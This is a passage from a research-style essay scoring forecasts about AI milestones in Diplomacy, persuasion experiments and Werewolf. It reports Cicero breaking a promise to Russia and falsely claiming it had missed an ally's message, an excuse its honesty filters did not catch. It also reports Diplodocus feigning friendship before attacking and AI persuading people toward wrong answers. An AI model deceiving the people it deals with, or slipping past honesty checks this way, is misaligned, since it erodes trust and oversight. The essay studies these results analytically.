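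Conversation affected Cicero's plans through the imitation model. In one example from the paper, Cicero is playing France and has proposed to England that they stop fighting. If England agrees, Cicero predicts an 85% chance that the English fleet will withdraw, and it pulls back its own fleet and starts moving its armies away from the coast. If England answers that it can't trust France, Cicero predicts a 90% chance of attack and keeps its armies where they are. If England agrees but also asks France to abandon two territories, Cicero withdraws the fleet but leaves the armies in place, because giving up the territories would make it too vulnerable.

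The planner also needed an estimate of how good a position would be several moves later. Bakhtin and colleagues trained this estimate by self-play, using piKL to keep both sides close to human behaviour.

### How Cicero wrote its messages

The dialogue model was a 2.7-billion-parameter language model trained on internet text and then on Diplomacy conversations. A model that only imitated those conversations would have sounded like an average player and might have proposed moves that made no sense. Meta's team therefore trained it to write messages that fitted a given plan, which they called an intent. For example, if the plan is for Italy to move into Bulgaria with Austrian support, the model might write to Austria, "Could you support me into BUL in return?"

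To train it this way, the researchers needed to know which plan each old message expressed. The orders players later gave were a poor guide, because some players had lied and others had changed their minds. So the researchers trained a separate model to infer the plan from the conversation, using only turns when players seemed to be telling the truth. On a small test set, its labels matched the messages 97% of the time, compared with 77% for a simpler method.

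During a game, the planner supplied the intent, which covered orders for both Cicero and the other player. For Cicero, it used the orders Cicero currently planned to give. For the other player, it chose the orders that were best for Cicero among those the player was fairly likely to accept. It recalculated both whenever Cicero sent or received a message.

Experts judged sample messages in 126 situations. They found 93% of Cicero's messages consistent with its plan, compared with 76% of those from a version given neither the plan nor the board. They rated 37% of Cicero's messages as notably high in quality, compared with 21% for the other version.

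Several filters then removed bad messages. Sixteen classifiers caught 83% of the nonsense in a test. Another filter dropped messages that contradicted the plan. A third reran the planner to predict how each message would change the other players' behaviour, and rejected those that would hurt Cicero. Without this last filter, Cicero might have told France which French territory it was about to attack, because it always wrote from its real plans.

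This design made Cicero mostly honest about its planned orders when it wrote a message, but it could change the plan afterwards. In one demonstration game, it promised Russia that it would stay out of Galicia and then moved an army in.

Cicero could also stay silent. Markus Zijlstra, an expert player who worked on Cicero, describes this in *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026). When Cicero had decided to attack an ally, all its honest draft messages would have given the attack away, so the filter rejected every one and the ally heard nothing. On the next turn, Cicero quite often apologised and claimed that it had not seen the ally's message in time. The filters checked messages against planned orders, so they didn't catch an excuse about the past. Zijlstra says the excuse worked surprisingly well, as long as Cicero didn't keep using it on the same person.

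### Forty games against people

Meta's Cicero played 40 games in a webDiplomacy league between 19 August and 13 October 2022. It faced 82 people and sent 5,277 messages, or about 130 a game. Its average score was 25.8%, more than twice its opponents' 12.4%, and it ranked in the top 10% of participants who played more than one game. It came second among the 19 who played at least five games, and it won an eight-game tournament with 21 entrants.

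"Twice the average" sounds more impressive than it is, because the seven scores in a game add up to about 100%, so every point Cicero gains lowers the average of the other six. Seven equal players would each score 14.3%, and Cicero scored 1.8 times that. The ranking is a better measure, and by that measure Cicero was strong but not clearly the best player in the league.

The league also suited a program because players had only five minutes to negotiate each turn. That is very little time for a person to write to six others, but a program can write long answers to all of them. Bakhtin and colleagues suspect that the time pressure also helped hide Cicero's mistakes, since hurried people make similar ones. They expect longer negotiations to be harder, because players then discuss more detailed plans.

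Anonymity also helped Cicero. A human who is betrayed may spend the rest of the game on revenge, and fear of this deters betrayal. A Cicero co-author explained in the LessWrong discussion that opponents in an anonymous game had to assume that any player might retaliate. Cicero benefited from that assumption without having to retaliate. The co-author added that it should play differently if everyone knew which player it was.

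Finally, Cicero considered how a message would affect the current turn but not how it would affect a relationship over the whole game. This limitation matters less in a two-hour game against strangers than in a long game against people who will meet again.

### Did Cicero win by talking?

As soon as Cicero's results came out, Jonathan Gratch, who studies negotiation programs at the University of Southern California, questioned how much its dialogue had contributed to them. He noted that experts had found roughly one message in ten inconsistent with Cicero's plan or the board.

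In *More Victories, Less Cooperation*, Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues (2024) tested Cicero in two ways. In the first, seven copies of Cicero played one another in 180 games, and only three of the seven could send messages. Those three used Cicero's normal language in a third of the games, could send only messages about moves in another third, and sent random messages from old games in the rest.

The content of the messages made almost no difference. The best condition, messages about moves only, added 0.2 supply centres compared with random messages (95% interval −0.5 to 0.9), while playing France instead of Russia added 2.8. But copies of Cicero share the same planner, so they already predict each other fairly well without talking, and talk could help them less than it would help people. The test is therefore weak evidence about how much talk helped Cicero against humans.

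The second test used 24 games with two to four people in each and Cicero in the remaining seats. Turns lasted ten minutes, and the players knew that programs were taking part. Cicero won 20 of the games, but its copies held 99 of the 168 seats and would have won about 14 games between them if all players had been equally good. Supply centres give a clearer comparison. Averaged over the seven powers, each copy of Cicero finished with about 6.0 centres and each human with about 3.3.

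To measure persuasion, Wongkamjan and colleagues asked people to enter their planned orders before each negotiation. If another player then suggested a different move and the person made it, they counted that as successful persuasion. For Cicero, they used the plan its software had recorded.

| Who tried to persuade whom | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Human to human | 21.1% |
| Cicero to human | 10.9% |
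| Human to Cicero | 8.6% |
| Cicero to Cicero | 7.0% |

Humans and Cicero each made this kind of suggestion in about 8% of their messages, which implies roughly 180 suggestions from people to other people and 560 from Cicero to people. With this many suggestions, chance is unlikely to explain the whole gap, although the software that detected them made mistakes.

The gap may reflect distrust of programs as much as a lack of skill. People marked 14.4% of Cicero's messages as lies, compared with 7.1% of other humans' messages, even though, according to the software's analysis, Cicero broke its commitments to people about half as often as people broke theirs to each other. People also lied to Cicero more often, with deliberate lies making up about 5% of the messages they sent it and about 2% of those they sent to other humans. If players discounted messages they thought a program had written,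 the same messages might have persuaded more of them in the anonymous league of 2022.

Zijlstra's account suggests that messages sometimes helped Cicero, since a false excuse could keep an ally who would otherwise have left. He also describes how a program can win trust without messages. He was playing Austria against Diplodocus, which Meta built for the version of the game without messages. Diplodocus, playing Italy, moved into one of his home territories. It then built fleets, which were little threat to him, and repeatedly ordered its units to support his for no tactical reason. He took this as an offer of friendship and lowered his guard, and Diplodocus launched a crippling attack.

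Cicero most likely won mainly because it gave better orders, and it negotiated well enough not to waste them. A direct test would be to enter a version that sends no messages in games where people can talk. But its silence would put off potential allies, so the test would probably show only that some talk is better than none.

### Scoring the forecasts

Brown and Kokotajlo both predicted too late a date if the league result counts as success. But neither specified short games, and Kokotajlo wrote of "human experts". Their forecasts are therefore also scored in the table against the stricter milestone of matching experts in full-length games, which no program appears to have reached.

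| Forecaster | Made | Forecast | When recorded | Wait ratio, league result | Wait ratio, experts in long games |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brown | 2019 | About 2029 | Recalled in 2022 | 3.3 | Below 1.4 |
| Gwern | 2020 | Not much harder than without talk | At the time | No date | No date |
| Bachrach | 2021 | "Early days" | At the time | No date | No date |
| Kokotajlo | 2021 | 2025 | At the time | 4.0 | Below 0.8 |

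Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* uses the first reading and lists Diplomacy among the few things Kokotajlo got wrong, because AI beat humans in late 2022, not in 2025 as he predicted. On the second reading, his forecast was too early. His ratio of 4.0 is sensitive to rounding because the actual wait was short. The ratio is about 3 if we count in months from August 2021, when he published the essay.

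Brown's forecast calls for more caution because he recalled it just after succeeding, when a long estimate made the achievement look greater. But he had little to gain from inventing it, and Gwern also says the authors expected it to take until 2029.

If we accept the league result, the forecasters seem to have overestimated how much deception the game requires. Andrew Goff, a three-time world champion who worked on Cicero, has said that lying is usually counterproductive because an exposed liar struggles to find allies. The president of the North American Diplomacy Federation agrees that most elite players avoid lying, which few outsiders would have guessed because the game is famous for betrayal. So a program that was mostly honest and proposed plans that helped both sides was playing much as good humans do.

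Kokotajlo also expected a different method. In his story, developers took a giant pretrained model, made it one part of a larger system and trained the whole system by trial and error. Meta instead joined several small specialised models by hand. Some people in the LessWrong discussion concluded that the game had been easier than they thought, and that they could learn little about AI in general from Cicero.

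Gwern concluded instead that researchers close to a problem underestimate what larger models and more computing can do. Others replied that Cicero's success owed at least as much to clever engineering. The disagreement matters because forecasters can extrapolate growth in computing but not clever engineering. Cicero fits both accounts. Its language model was small for 2022 but would have been among the largest in the world three years earlier, and Cicero would have played much worse without its planner and filters.

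Gwern was more surprised that Meta had funded the work, since Diplomacy is a niche game even among board games. Forecasters might try to allow for this by asking what would happen if a major laboratory made a serious attempt. Gwern objected that laboratories tend to hide their failures, so outsiders would not know whether one had made such an attempt.

### Is any program superhuman?

The Metaculus question *When will AI first be revealed to be superhuman* (2022) has covered Diplomacy since 13 July 2022, four months before Meta announced Cicero. It was still open in August 2025, so neither the league result nor the 20 wins in 24 games had resolved it.

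Between December 2024 and August 2025, the median forecast on Metaculus slipped by about a year, from 20 November 2025 to 26 November 2026. The middle half of the probability in August ran from September 2025 to September 2028. The shift resembles the habit Scott Alexander suspected in the researcher surveys. It may also reflect the views of very few people, because only 98 had ever made a forecast on the question and just three of them had joined since December.

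Late November 2026 has passed, and no program seems to have qualified. The December 2024 median therefore has a wait ratio below 0.5. The August 2025 median's ratio is only just below 1, which so far is almost no evidence of how accurate it is.

Wongkamjan and colleagues think their results strongly suggest that Cicero has superhuman strategy, and in August 2026 Dharna and colleagues described Cicero and Diplodocus as playing variants of Diplomacy "at superhuman levels". Some expert testimony supports this, at least for Diplodocus. Zijlstra says it raised the standard of play in the version without talk, for example by playing Germany as a naval power. That left Germany's western border weak, but most French players didn't attack because they didn't see a German fleet as a threat. He has since adopted some of its ideas, though not that opening, which he finds uncomfortably risky.

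The evidence is weaker for the full game. Cicero was one of the better players in a league in 2022, and copies of it filled most of the seats in the 2024 study. In a convincing demonstration, one copy would face six leading players who had normal negotiating time and knew that a program was playing, over enough games to rule out luck. Each game would take hours of every player's time, and nobody seems to have planned such a test.

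### Language models at Diplomacy

General-purpose language models can now play the full game without special training. For *Democratizing Diplomacy*, Duffy, Paech and colleagues (2025) built software that describes the board in text, lists the legal moves and passes messages between players. Each model they tested played France in 20 games against six copies of Devstral-Small, a small open model. OpenAI's o3 and Kimi-K2, from the Chinese company Moonshot, scored highest.

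The models still played clumsily. The game rejected 6 to 14% of their orders as invalid, although every prompt listed the legal ones. They also wasted many turns by ordering units to stay where they were. Mistral-Small, another small model, did this with 59% of its orders. That share fell to 24% when Duffy and colleagues rewrote the instructions to demand attacks. With the most aggressive instructions, Devstral-Small won 9 of 10 games as France, up from 3 of 10. Anyone forecasting how well a language model will play therefore needs to specify who may write its instructions and how much help they may contain.

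Other players stayed friendlier to o3 than to Kimi-K2 as their armies grew, but exchanging messages did not clearly help o3. With messages, o3 led Kimi-K2 by only 0.65 points on the game score, a difference well within chance. Without messages, it led by 3.1 points. Duffy and colleagues suggest that good relationships may have made o3 reluctant to take territory from its allies. Twenty games per model are too few to be sure, and the researchers did not report testing whether the two leads differed.

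All the opponents in these games were language models, so the scores can't be compared with Cicero's. Other recent work has the same limitation or leaves out negotiation. *DipLLM* (2025) trained an 8-billion-parameter language model for the version of Diplomacy without messages. *Measuring Fine-Grained Negotiation Tactics of Humans and LLMs in Diplomacy* (2025) does compare how people and models negotiate, and notes that many earlier studies with language models looked mostly at who won.

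In November 2022 one participant in the LessWrong discussion expected somebody to match Cicero with a more general model "in the next year or two". Four years later nobody appears to have published such a result against human players, so the wait ratio is below 0.5 even using the later date. General models have improved greatly since then, and the prediction site Manifold has a separate question about how general-purpose models do at Diplomacy. Meta had to build a planner, a dialogue model and a set of filters to reach the top 10% of a league. Testing whether a current model can do the same would take a few dozen games with people who agree to play against it.

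## Persuasion and social deduction, 2023 to 2026: forecasts and measurements

In experiments between October 2025 and May 2026, language models changed people's opinions more than champion debaters did. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, had predicted in 2023 that AI would become superhuman at persuasion early, but he gave no date. Hardly anyone else made a forecast that can be scored. The experiments test skill at talking more directly than Cicero's Diplomacy results, which depended heavily on good moves. AI's lead depends on which people it faces, how fast it may write and how long the effect has to last. Language models also play social deduction games such as Werewolf, but the main rankings only compare them with one another.

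### Predictions without dates

On 25 October 2023 Altman posted that AI would probably be "capable of superhuman persuasion well before it is superhuman at general intelligence", and that this might lead to "some very strange outcomes". The prediction, reproduced in the University of Birmingham's *Super-persuasive AI*, would be wrong if superhuman general intelligence came before superhuman persuasion or soon after it. Altman didn't say which people AI would have to out-persuade, or what it would have to persuade anyone to do. Two years later, in Conversations with Tyler's *Sam Altman on Trust, Persuasion, and the Future of Intelligence* (2025), he was more worried about accidental persuasion by AI than about an intentional takeover.

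Some sceptics expected AI to surpass people at mathematics before persuasion, arguing that evolution had shaped people to persuade one another but not to prove theorems. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained humans at "persuading people to act against their own self-interest". Their reasons were different: they thought that much of what decides whether someone is persuaded is unpredictable, and that people already persuade about as well as is possible. They admitted that the prediction needed to be more precise, because they had not decided how much to allow for minor human weaknesses such as limited patience.

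A third group made a narrower prediction based on data. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of a log scaling law for political persuasion*, showed 25,982 American adults a short political message by a person or by one of 24 language models, or no message at all. A message from a model of average size moved opinion by 5.8 points on a 100-point scale. Each unit of the natural logarithm of a model's size added 1.26 points, so a model ten times larger should gain

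1.26 × ln 10 = 2.9 points.

Extending that line would have predicted further gains, each requiring a tenfold larger model. Hackenburg and colleagues instead forecast an "imminent ceiling", because the larger models' advantage seemed to come from writing coherently and staying on topic, which the best models already did perfectly. Their forecast covered only model size and single messages, and they noted that models trained to persuade might do better. *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics*, a review from December 2024, also reported the conclusion that size alone was unlikely to have a dramatic effect. Another survey, *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), made nearly the opposite prediction, that superhuman persuasion systems "seem likely to become a commodity", but it gave no date either.

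### A question about OpenAI's risk ratings

The most definite forecasts were about how OpenAI would rate the risk of its own models. It used to rate them in four areas, including persuasion, on a scale from Low to Critical. *AI 2025 Forecasts* (Binksmith, Dean and Lifland, 2025) describes a survey, open from 30 November 2024 to 20 January 2025, that asked whether OpenAI would report a model with a persuasion rating of High or above by 31 December 2025. The rating at the time was Medium.

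Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports a median forecast of 40%. Half of the 421 respondents expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2030, so they were hardly sceptics about AI. In February 2025, ten forecasters on Metaculus' *Will an AI system be reported by OpenAI as of December 31st* (2025) gave almost the same answer, 41%.

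Nobody can score these forecasts because OpenAI removed persuasion from the framework in April 2025. It said it would handle persuasion risks in other ways, such as restricting the use of its tools for political campaigning. According to Epoch AI, the ratings in the other three areas all rose during 2025, although the median forecasts for those areas had been 30%, 60% and 65%. The persuasion rating might also have risen, but the forecasters would still have been predicting how OpenAI applied its own scale, not whether a model could out-persuade people.

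No one seems to have asked experts to predict the result of a particular persuasion experiment before researchers ran it. Such a forecast would have been the closest equivalent to the bookmakers' odds on Libratus.

### The first contests with people

Unlike a chess match, a persuasion experiment usually measures a change in opinion rather than producing a winner. Researchers ask people how strongly they agree with a statement, have a person or a program argue with them, and then ask again. They compare the change with that in a control group that did not hear the argument.

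*On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi et al., 2025) describes one of the best-known contests, in which participants debated online against either GPT-4 or another person. According to Reason's *AI Chatbots Might Already Be Better Than Humans at Debating*, in some debates the opponent also received personal information about the participant, including age, sex, ethnicity, employment and political affiliation. Ticong (2025), in *'Fascinating and Terrifying'*, reported that the study had 900 participants, that GPT-4 beat humans in 64% of debates, and that it was 81% more likely to shift opinions when it tailored its arguments.

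These two figures are really the same result. An 81% increase in the odds turns even odds into 1.81 to 1, and

1.81 / (1 + 1.81) = 64%.

The 64% figure applies to GPT-4 with personal information and leaves out debates in which the two sides were equally persuasive, so "AI wins 64% of arguments" is an overstatement.

Salvi's human debaters had no financial reason to try hard. Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) therefore paid people to persuade in *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*. They recruited 1,242 people, most of whom took a ten-question quiz and earned money for correct answers. About a fifth of the quiz takers worked alone as a control group. The rest each chatted with a persuader, either a person or Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, who argued for an assigned answer that was sometimes right and sometimes wrong.

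| Assigned answer | Followed Claude | Followed a person | Difference, points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 88.6% | 85.1% | 3.5 |
| Wrong | 45.7% | 35.4% | 10.3 |
| All questions | 67.5% | 59.9% | 7.6 |

Persuading people to choose wrong answers is the better test of persuasion, because many quiz takers would have chosen the right answers anyway. Claude's influence declined over the ten questions, while the human persuaders' did not, so its lead shrank. Liu and colleagues suggest that people complied less once they discovered that the AI was unreliable.

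Other experiments found no advantage for AI. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, December 2025) combined seven studies with 17,422 participants. The average difference between AI and people was 0.02 standard deviations, which is practically zero, but the results varied widely. Differences between the studies' models and settings statistically explained about 82% of that variation, though some of that fit may be luck because there were only 12 estimates. Someone forecasting the next contest from this average would have expected a tie.

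### What happened to the ceiling

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) partially tested the forecast of a ceiling. In the study, 76,977 British adults each talked with one of 19 models about one of 707 political issues. GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive in conversation than through a single 200-word message, and GPT-4.5 was 52% more persuasive.

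| Change | Gain, points |
|---|---|
| Ten times as much computing in training, all models | 1.6 |
| The same, only models fully trained by their developers | 0.3, compatible with zero |
| GPT-4o from March 2025 instead of August 2024 | 3.5 |
| Choosing each reply with a second model that predicts its effect (open models) | 2.3 |
| Telling the model to use facts and evidence | 2.3 |
| Giving the model personal information | 0.4 |

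Among the leading companies' finished models, size made little measurable difference to persuasiveness, much as the 2024 forecast implied. But the newer of two GPT-4o versions, which were about the same size, was 3.5 points more persuasive than the one from seven months earlier. Anyone who read "imminent ceiling" as a forecast about AI persuasion in general would have expected too little progress. In chess, forecasters could follow computer speed because it was the main cause of improvement. Model size was a less useful guide to persuasion because training and instructions mattered more.

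Personal information made models only slightly more persuasive, contrary to a common expectation that AI would persuade mainly by tailoring its arguments to each person. Models were most persuasive when instructed to provide information, and the methods that made them more persuasive also made them less accurate.

These experiments did not include human persuaders, so they couldn't show whether any of the models was superhuman.

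### Champion debaters and canvassers

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, ran the most demanding comparison so far, with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 people to persuade. In the first three of their four experiments, each person rated a British policy, exchanged messages with a persuader for about 14 minutes, and rated the policy again. They didn't know whether the persuader was human. The AI persuaders were several leading models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, instructed to persuade by giving information.

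The researchers recruited several kinds of human opponent:

- 132 ordinary people, recruited online.
- 87 of the best performers from a four-round persuasion tournament with 1,154 entrants.
- 56 competitive debaters, all of whom had reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition. Four were world champions. They chose the issues and spent about eight paid hours on research.
- 19 professional canvassers from a fundraising firm, typically with about 10,000 conversations behind them.

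All but the first group competed for prizes of up to £1,000. After losing, 43 of the debaters returned for two four-hour coaching sessions. They could practise against the AI, see which of their own conversations had worked, and read what the AI would have written at any point in those conversations.

| Comparison | AI's lead, points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary people | 8.2 | 6.7 to 9.7 |
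| Professional canvassers | 5.9 | 4.3 to 7.5 |
| Tournament winners | 5.6 | 4.1 to 7.1 |
| Champion debaters | 4.6 | 3.1 to 6.1 |
| Coached debaters | 4.1 | 2.5 to 5.7 |
| Coached debaters, with AI at human speed and length | 0.0 | −1.7 to 1.6 |
| All human persuaders, 5 to 10 months later | 1.5 | 0.5 to 2.4 |

The choice of human opponent can almost halve AI's lead, and limiting the speed and length of AI's replies removes it. After coaching, the debaters' persuasive effect rose by only 1.0 point, which could be chance. No individual did better than AI. The highest estimate for any person in the first two experiments was 9.9 points, compared with 13.9 for AI.

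The AI normally answered in under a second with about 294 words, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When Hackenburg and colleagues made the AI wait about 92 seconds and limited its messages to about 55 words, it did no better than the coached debaters.

AlphaStar's critics had raised a similar question about speed in StarCraft. The unrestricted result is the relevant one for judging what AI can do to public opinion, because nobody running a campaign would slow the program down. The tie is more informative about whether AI chooses better arguments than a champion debater. On this evidence, AI is superhuman at supplying arguments but not clearly at choosing them.

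The amount of information seems to explain much of the difference. The unrestricted AI made about 37 checkable factual claims per conversation, compared with about 12 for the limited version. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect. This is a correlation, and the limits changed both speed and length, so fluency or the quantity of text may also have contributed. Counting only accurate claims gave a weaker correlation. The share of a partner's claims that were false had almost no relation to whether people thought the partner had made things up.

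This bears on Narayanan and Kapoor's unresolved caveat. Writing slowly is a human limitation much like having little patience, and they had not specified how much allowance to make for such limitations. Whether AI "meaningfully" outperformed people depends on that allowance.

### How long, and at what cost

The effects faded considerably. Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people again in September 2026, five to ten months after their conversations, and 2,782 participants from the first three experiments responded. Among them, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero. In the 2025 experiments, 36 to 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after one month. Whether a forecast that AI will "change people's minds" proves correct could therefore depend on how long after the conversation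 opinions are measured.

Most of these measurements are also of stated opinions, which people can change easily. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026), Hackenburg and other colleagues also measured behaviour and found that AI conversations had sizable effects on it. But effects on attitudes did not necessarily match effects on behaviour, and information-dense conversations, which changed opinions most, were less effective at producing political action. A good forecast of opinion change may therefore not be a good forecast of what people do.

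In Hackenburg and colleagues' fourth experiment, people received a £1 bonus and could donate any part of it to Save the Children after talking with either Claude Opus 4.6 or a canvasser. The canvassers came from a firm that had raised more than £800,000 for the charity. Compared with a control conversation, the canvassers increased the average donation by 6.6 pence and Claude by 21.3 pence. About four and a half months later, neither had a detectable effect on a new donation.

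Giving away up to £1 is real behaviour, but it is weak evidence against Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction. They had objected to an earlier test in which people could give up £20, because people often donate to charity willingly. The quiz takers who followed Claude to wrong answers lost money, but believed they were acting in their own interest. Neither experiment asked people to do something they knew would harm them. Researchers could hardly run such a test ethically with high stakes, so this prediction may remain unresolved for a long time.

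The experiments also tested only typed conversations between strangers, though canvassers usually speak to people. They left out most persuasion by someone people know or can see, and no salespeople, negotiators or politicians took part. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, called the results "definitive" in his newsletter, though he also noted that artificial constraints could bring people level with AI (Clark 2026, *Import AI 462*). "Definitive" seems fair for typed conversations between strangers.

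### Scoring a forecast of "superhuman persuasion"

The table scores a hypothetical forecast that adds "within three years" as a median to the prediction Altman posted in October 2023. The dates used for the two results are their publication dates.

| What counts as superhuman persuasion | Reached? | Wait ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Beating paid ordinary people in a quiz chat | Yes, May 2025 | 1.9 |
| Beating champion debaters in typed conversation | Yes, June 2026 | 1.1 |
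| Beating them at human speed and length | No, tied | Below 0.95 |
| Beating expert persuaders face to face | Not tested | Unknown |
| Getting people to harm themselves knowingly | Not tested | Unknown |

The forecast was much too late, almost exactly right or too early, depending on the definition. Altman's actual prediction does well on either of the first two definitions, since AI has not yet become superhuman at general intelligence. It has no such support if he meant a program that could talk almost anyone into almost anything. Among people who initially opposed the policy, 48% supported it after talking with the AI, compared with 24 to 34% for the human groups, but the AI still failed to persuade slightly more than half.

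Forecasters would have had trouble finding a trend in persuasion to extend. A chess program can play thousands of games against other programs overnight, but as Hackenburg and colleagues explained in 2024, researchers can only measure persuasion reliably on real people. In 2026, groups of about 1,000 human-led conversations gave a margin of error of about 1.5 points on AI's lead. That is nearly as large as the 1.6-point gain associated with ten times as much computing in the 2025 experiments, so a forecaster could easily mistake random variation for a generation of progress.

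The scores also aren't comparable from one experiment to the next. The 2024 experiment used single messages about American policies, while the later ones used conversations about British policies and different control groups. Opinions on some issues are easier to change than on others, and in the 2024 data the average effect varied between issues with a standard deviation of 2.3 points. Researchers would need to keep the issues, participants and human opponents similar for several years to plot a line like Levy's for chess.

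### Werewolf

Werewolf has a winner, so it avoids some of these problems. The werewolves know one another and secretly remove a villager each night, and each day the players vote to remove someone. The villagers win if they remove every werewolf, and the werewolves win once there are at least as many of them as villagers. Some villagers usually have special powers. The seer, for example, can secretly learn another player's role.

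A raw win rate is hard to interpret because the sides are unequal. Take six players, two of them werewolves, with no special powers and completely random votes. After the first night five players remain, and the villagers lose unless they remove a werewolf, which has a probability of 2/5. After the second night three remain, and they must remove the last werewolf, with a probability of 1/3. Their chance of winning is

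2/5 × 1/3 = 13%.

With eight players and two werewolves, the same reasoning gives villagers a 23% chance of winning. A 30% win rate would therefore be better than chance for villagers but far below chance for werewolves.

The French company Foaster ran an early ranking of language models at the game Werewolf in 2025. In Foaster's *Round-robin results, role-conditioned Elo, and early behavior signals*, each pair of seven models played ten matches, and each model received separate ratings as werewolf and as villager. GPT-5 came first after 210 games, according to The Decoder. Each model played only 60 games, so luck could easily move a 50% win rate by six or seven points.

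Google's data science platform Kaggle added Werewolf and poker to its Game Arena on 2 February 2026. Kaggle's *Evaluating LLMs by finding werewolves* (2026) describes Werewolf as the company's first team game and a test of communication, cooperation and deduction. Google's own Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash led all the rankings at the time, according to The Decoder's *Gemini models dominate new AI rankings for strategic board games*.

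Neither ranking included skilled human players. A model that deceives other models may be exploiting habits that people don't share, just as Diplomacy programs could learn conventions that worked only with copies of themselves. Nobody seems to have published a dated forecast for Werewolf that could be scored against these results.

It is also uncertain how much reasoning about other players the game requires. In *Triadic Werewolf*, Mittal (2026) points out that when a game has a single hidden side, every clue points towards that side. A model that is good with language could therefore do well by noticing suspicious wording, without working out what anyone wants. Mittal's version adds a Jester, a role that in most versions of the game wins by being voted out, so a player who acts suspiciously might be a werewolf who has made a mistake or a Jester who wants votes. *MindGames* (2026), by the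 organisers of a competition at the 2025 NeurIPS machine learning conference, argues that tests based on one game miss much of the social reasoning that real situations require. The organisers built an arena with several games.

A forecast of how well a model will play Werewolf with people would have to specify the other players. A model playing with seven experts can play well and still lose because its teammates vote badly. A fairer test would put the model and a skilled person in the same role in similar games and compare how often their teams win. The model alone would have to play about 400 games, each with seven people, to distinguish a 55% win rate from 50%.

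## Did forecasters misjudge hidden information and persuasion?

The dated forecasts don't show that people misjudged hidden information or negotiation more than calculation. Chess and Go both have perfect information, yet forecasters mostly expected milestones too early in chess and too late in Go. The gap between those errors is larger than any difference in error between the kinds of game. The evidence is thin because it covers only six games, and players negotiate in only one of them.

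### The forecasts in one table

As before, a positive error or a wait ratio below 1 means that the forecast was too early. In 1957 Simon gave chess ten years, and it took forty:

1997 − 1967 = +30 years, and 10/40 = 0.25.

Coulom gave Go about ten years in 2014, and it took about two:

2016 − 2024 = −8 years, and 10/2 = 5.

The researchers surveyed in 2016 gave poker three years, and it took three:

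2019 − 2019 = 0 years, and 3/3 = 1.

AI has not yet beaten the best StarCraft player. The 2016 researchers expected this to take five years, and about ten and a half have passed, so the ratio of predicted to actual time is below 5/10.5, or 0.48.

In the table, a "remark" is something a person said in conversation, to a reporter, or in an online discussion. "Trend" covers forecasts based on a measured rate of progress or a calculation of computer speed.

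| Forecaster | Made | Game | Kind | Predicted | Outcome | Error, years | Wait ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simon | 1957 | Chess | Talk | 1967 | 1997 | +30 | 0.25 |
| McCarthy | 1968 | Chess, against Levy | Bet | 1978 | 1989 | +11 | 0.48 |
| Newborn | 1982 | Chess | Remark | 1987 | 1997 | +10 | 0.33 |
| Valvo | 1982 | Chess | Remark | 1992 | 1997 | +5 | 0.67 |
| The Spracklens | 1982 | Chess | Remark | 1997 | 1997 | 0 | 1.00 |
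| Thompson | 1982 | Chess | Remark | After 2002 | 1997 | Beyond −5 | Above 1.33 |
| Levy's line | 1986 | Chess | Trend | 1994 | 1997 | +3 | 0.73 |
| Berliner | 1989 | Chess | Remark | 1993 | 1997 | +4 | 0.50 |
| Edmonton median | 1989 | Chess | Survey | 2000 | 1997 | −3 | 1.38 |
| Deep Thought team | 1990 | Chess | Trend | 1992 | 1997 | +5 | 0.29 |
| Hyatt | 1993 | Chess | Remark | 2015 | 1997 | −18 | 5.50 |
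| Levy | About 1994 | Go | Remark | 2035 | 2016 | −19 | 1.86 |
| Hut | 1997 | Go | Remark | 2097 | 2016 | −81 | 5.26 |
| Hsu | 2007 | Go | Trend | 2017 | 2016 | −1 | 1.11 |
| Yamashita | 2011 | Go | Trend | 2015 | 2016 | +1 | 0.80 |
| Turing centenary audience | 2012 | Go | Show of hands | 2022 or later | 2016 | −6 or beyond | 2.7 or more |
| Bostrom | 2014 | Go | Trend | 2024 | 2016 | −8 | 5.00 |
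| Coulom | 2014 | Go | Remark | 2024 | 2016 | −8 | 5.00 |
| Bowling | 2015 | Go | Remark | 2020 | 2016 | −4 | 5.00 |
| AI researchers | 2016 | Poker | Survey | 2019 | 2019 | 0 | 1.00 |
| Bridge forum user | 2017 | Bridge | Remark | 2021 | Open in 2022 | +1 or more | Below 0.8 |
| AI researchers | 2016 | StarCraft | Survey | 2021 | Open | +5 or more | Below 0.48 |
| Brundage | 2017 | StarCraft, any professional | Written | 2018 | 2018 | 0 | 1.0 |
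| Churchill | 2017 | StarCraft | Remark | About 2025 | Open | +1 or more | Below 0.8 |
| Korzekwa's respondents | 2019 | StarCraft | Survey | 2021 | Open | +5 or more | Below 0.26 |
| AI researchers | 2022 | StarCraft | Survey | 2025 | Open | +1 or more | Below 0.7 |
| Brown | 2019 | Diplomacy | Remark | 2029 | 2022 | −7 | 3.3 |
| Kokotajlo | 2021 | Diplomacy | Written | 2025 | 2022 | −3 | 4.0 |
| LessWrong user | 2022 | Diplomacy, general model | Remark | 2024 | Open | +2 or more | Below 0.5 |
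| Metaculus median | 2024 | Diplomacy, superhuman | Platform | 2025 | Open | +1 or more | Below 0.5 |

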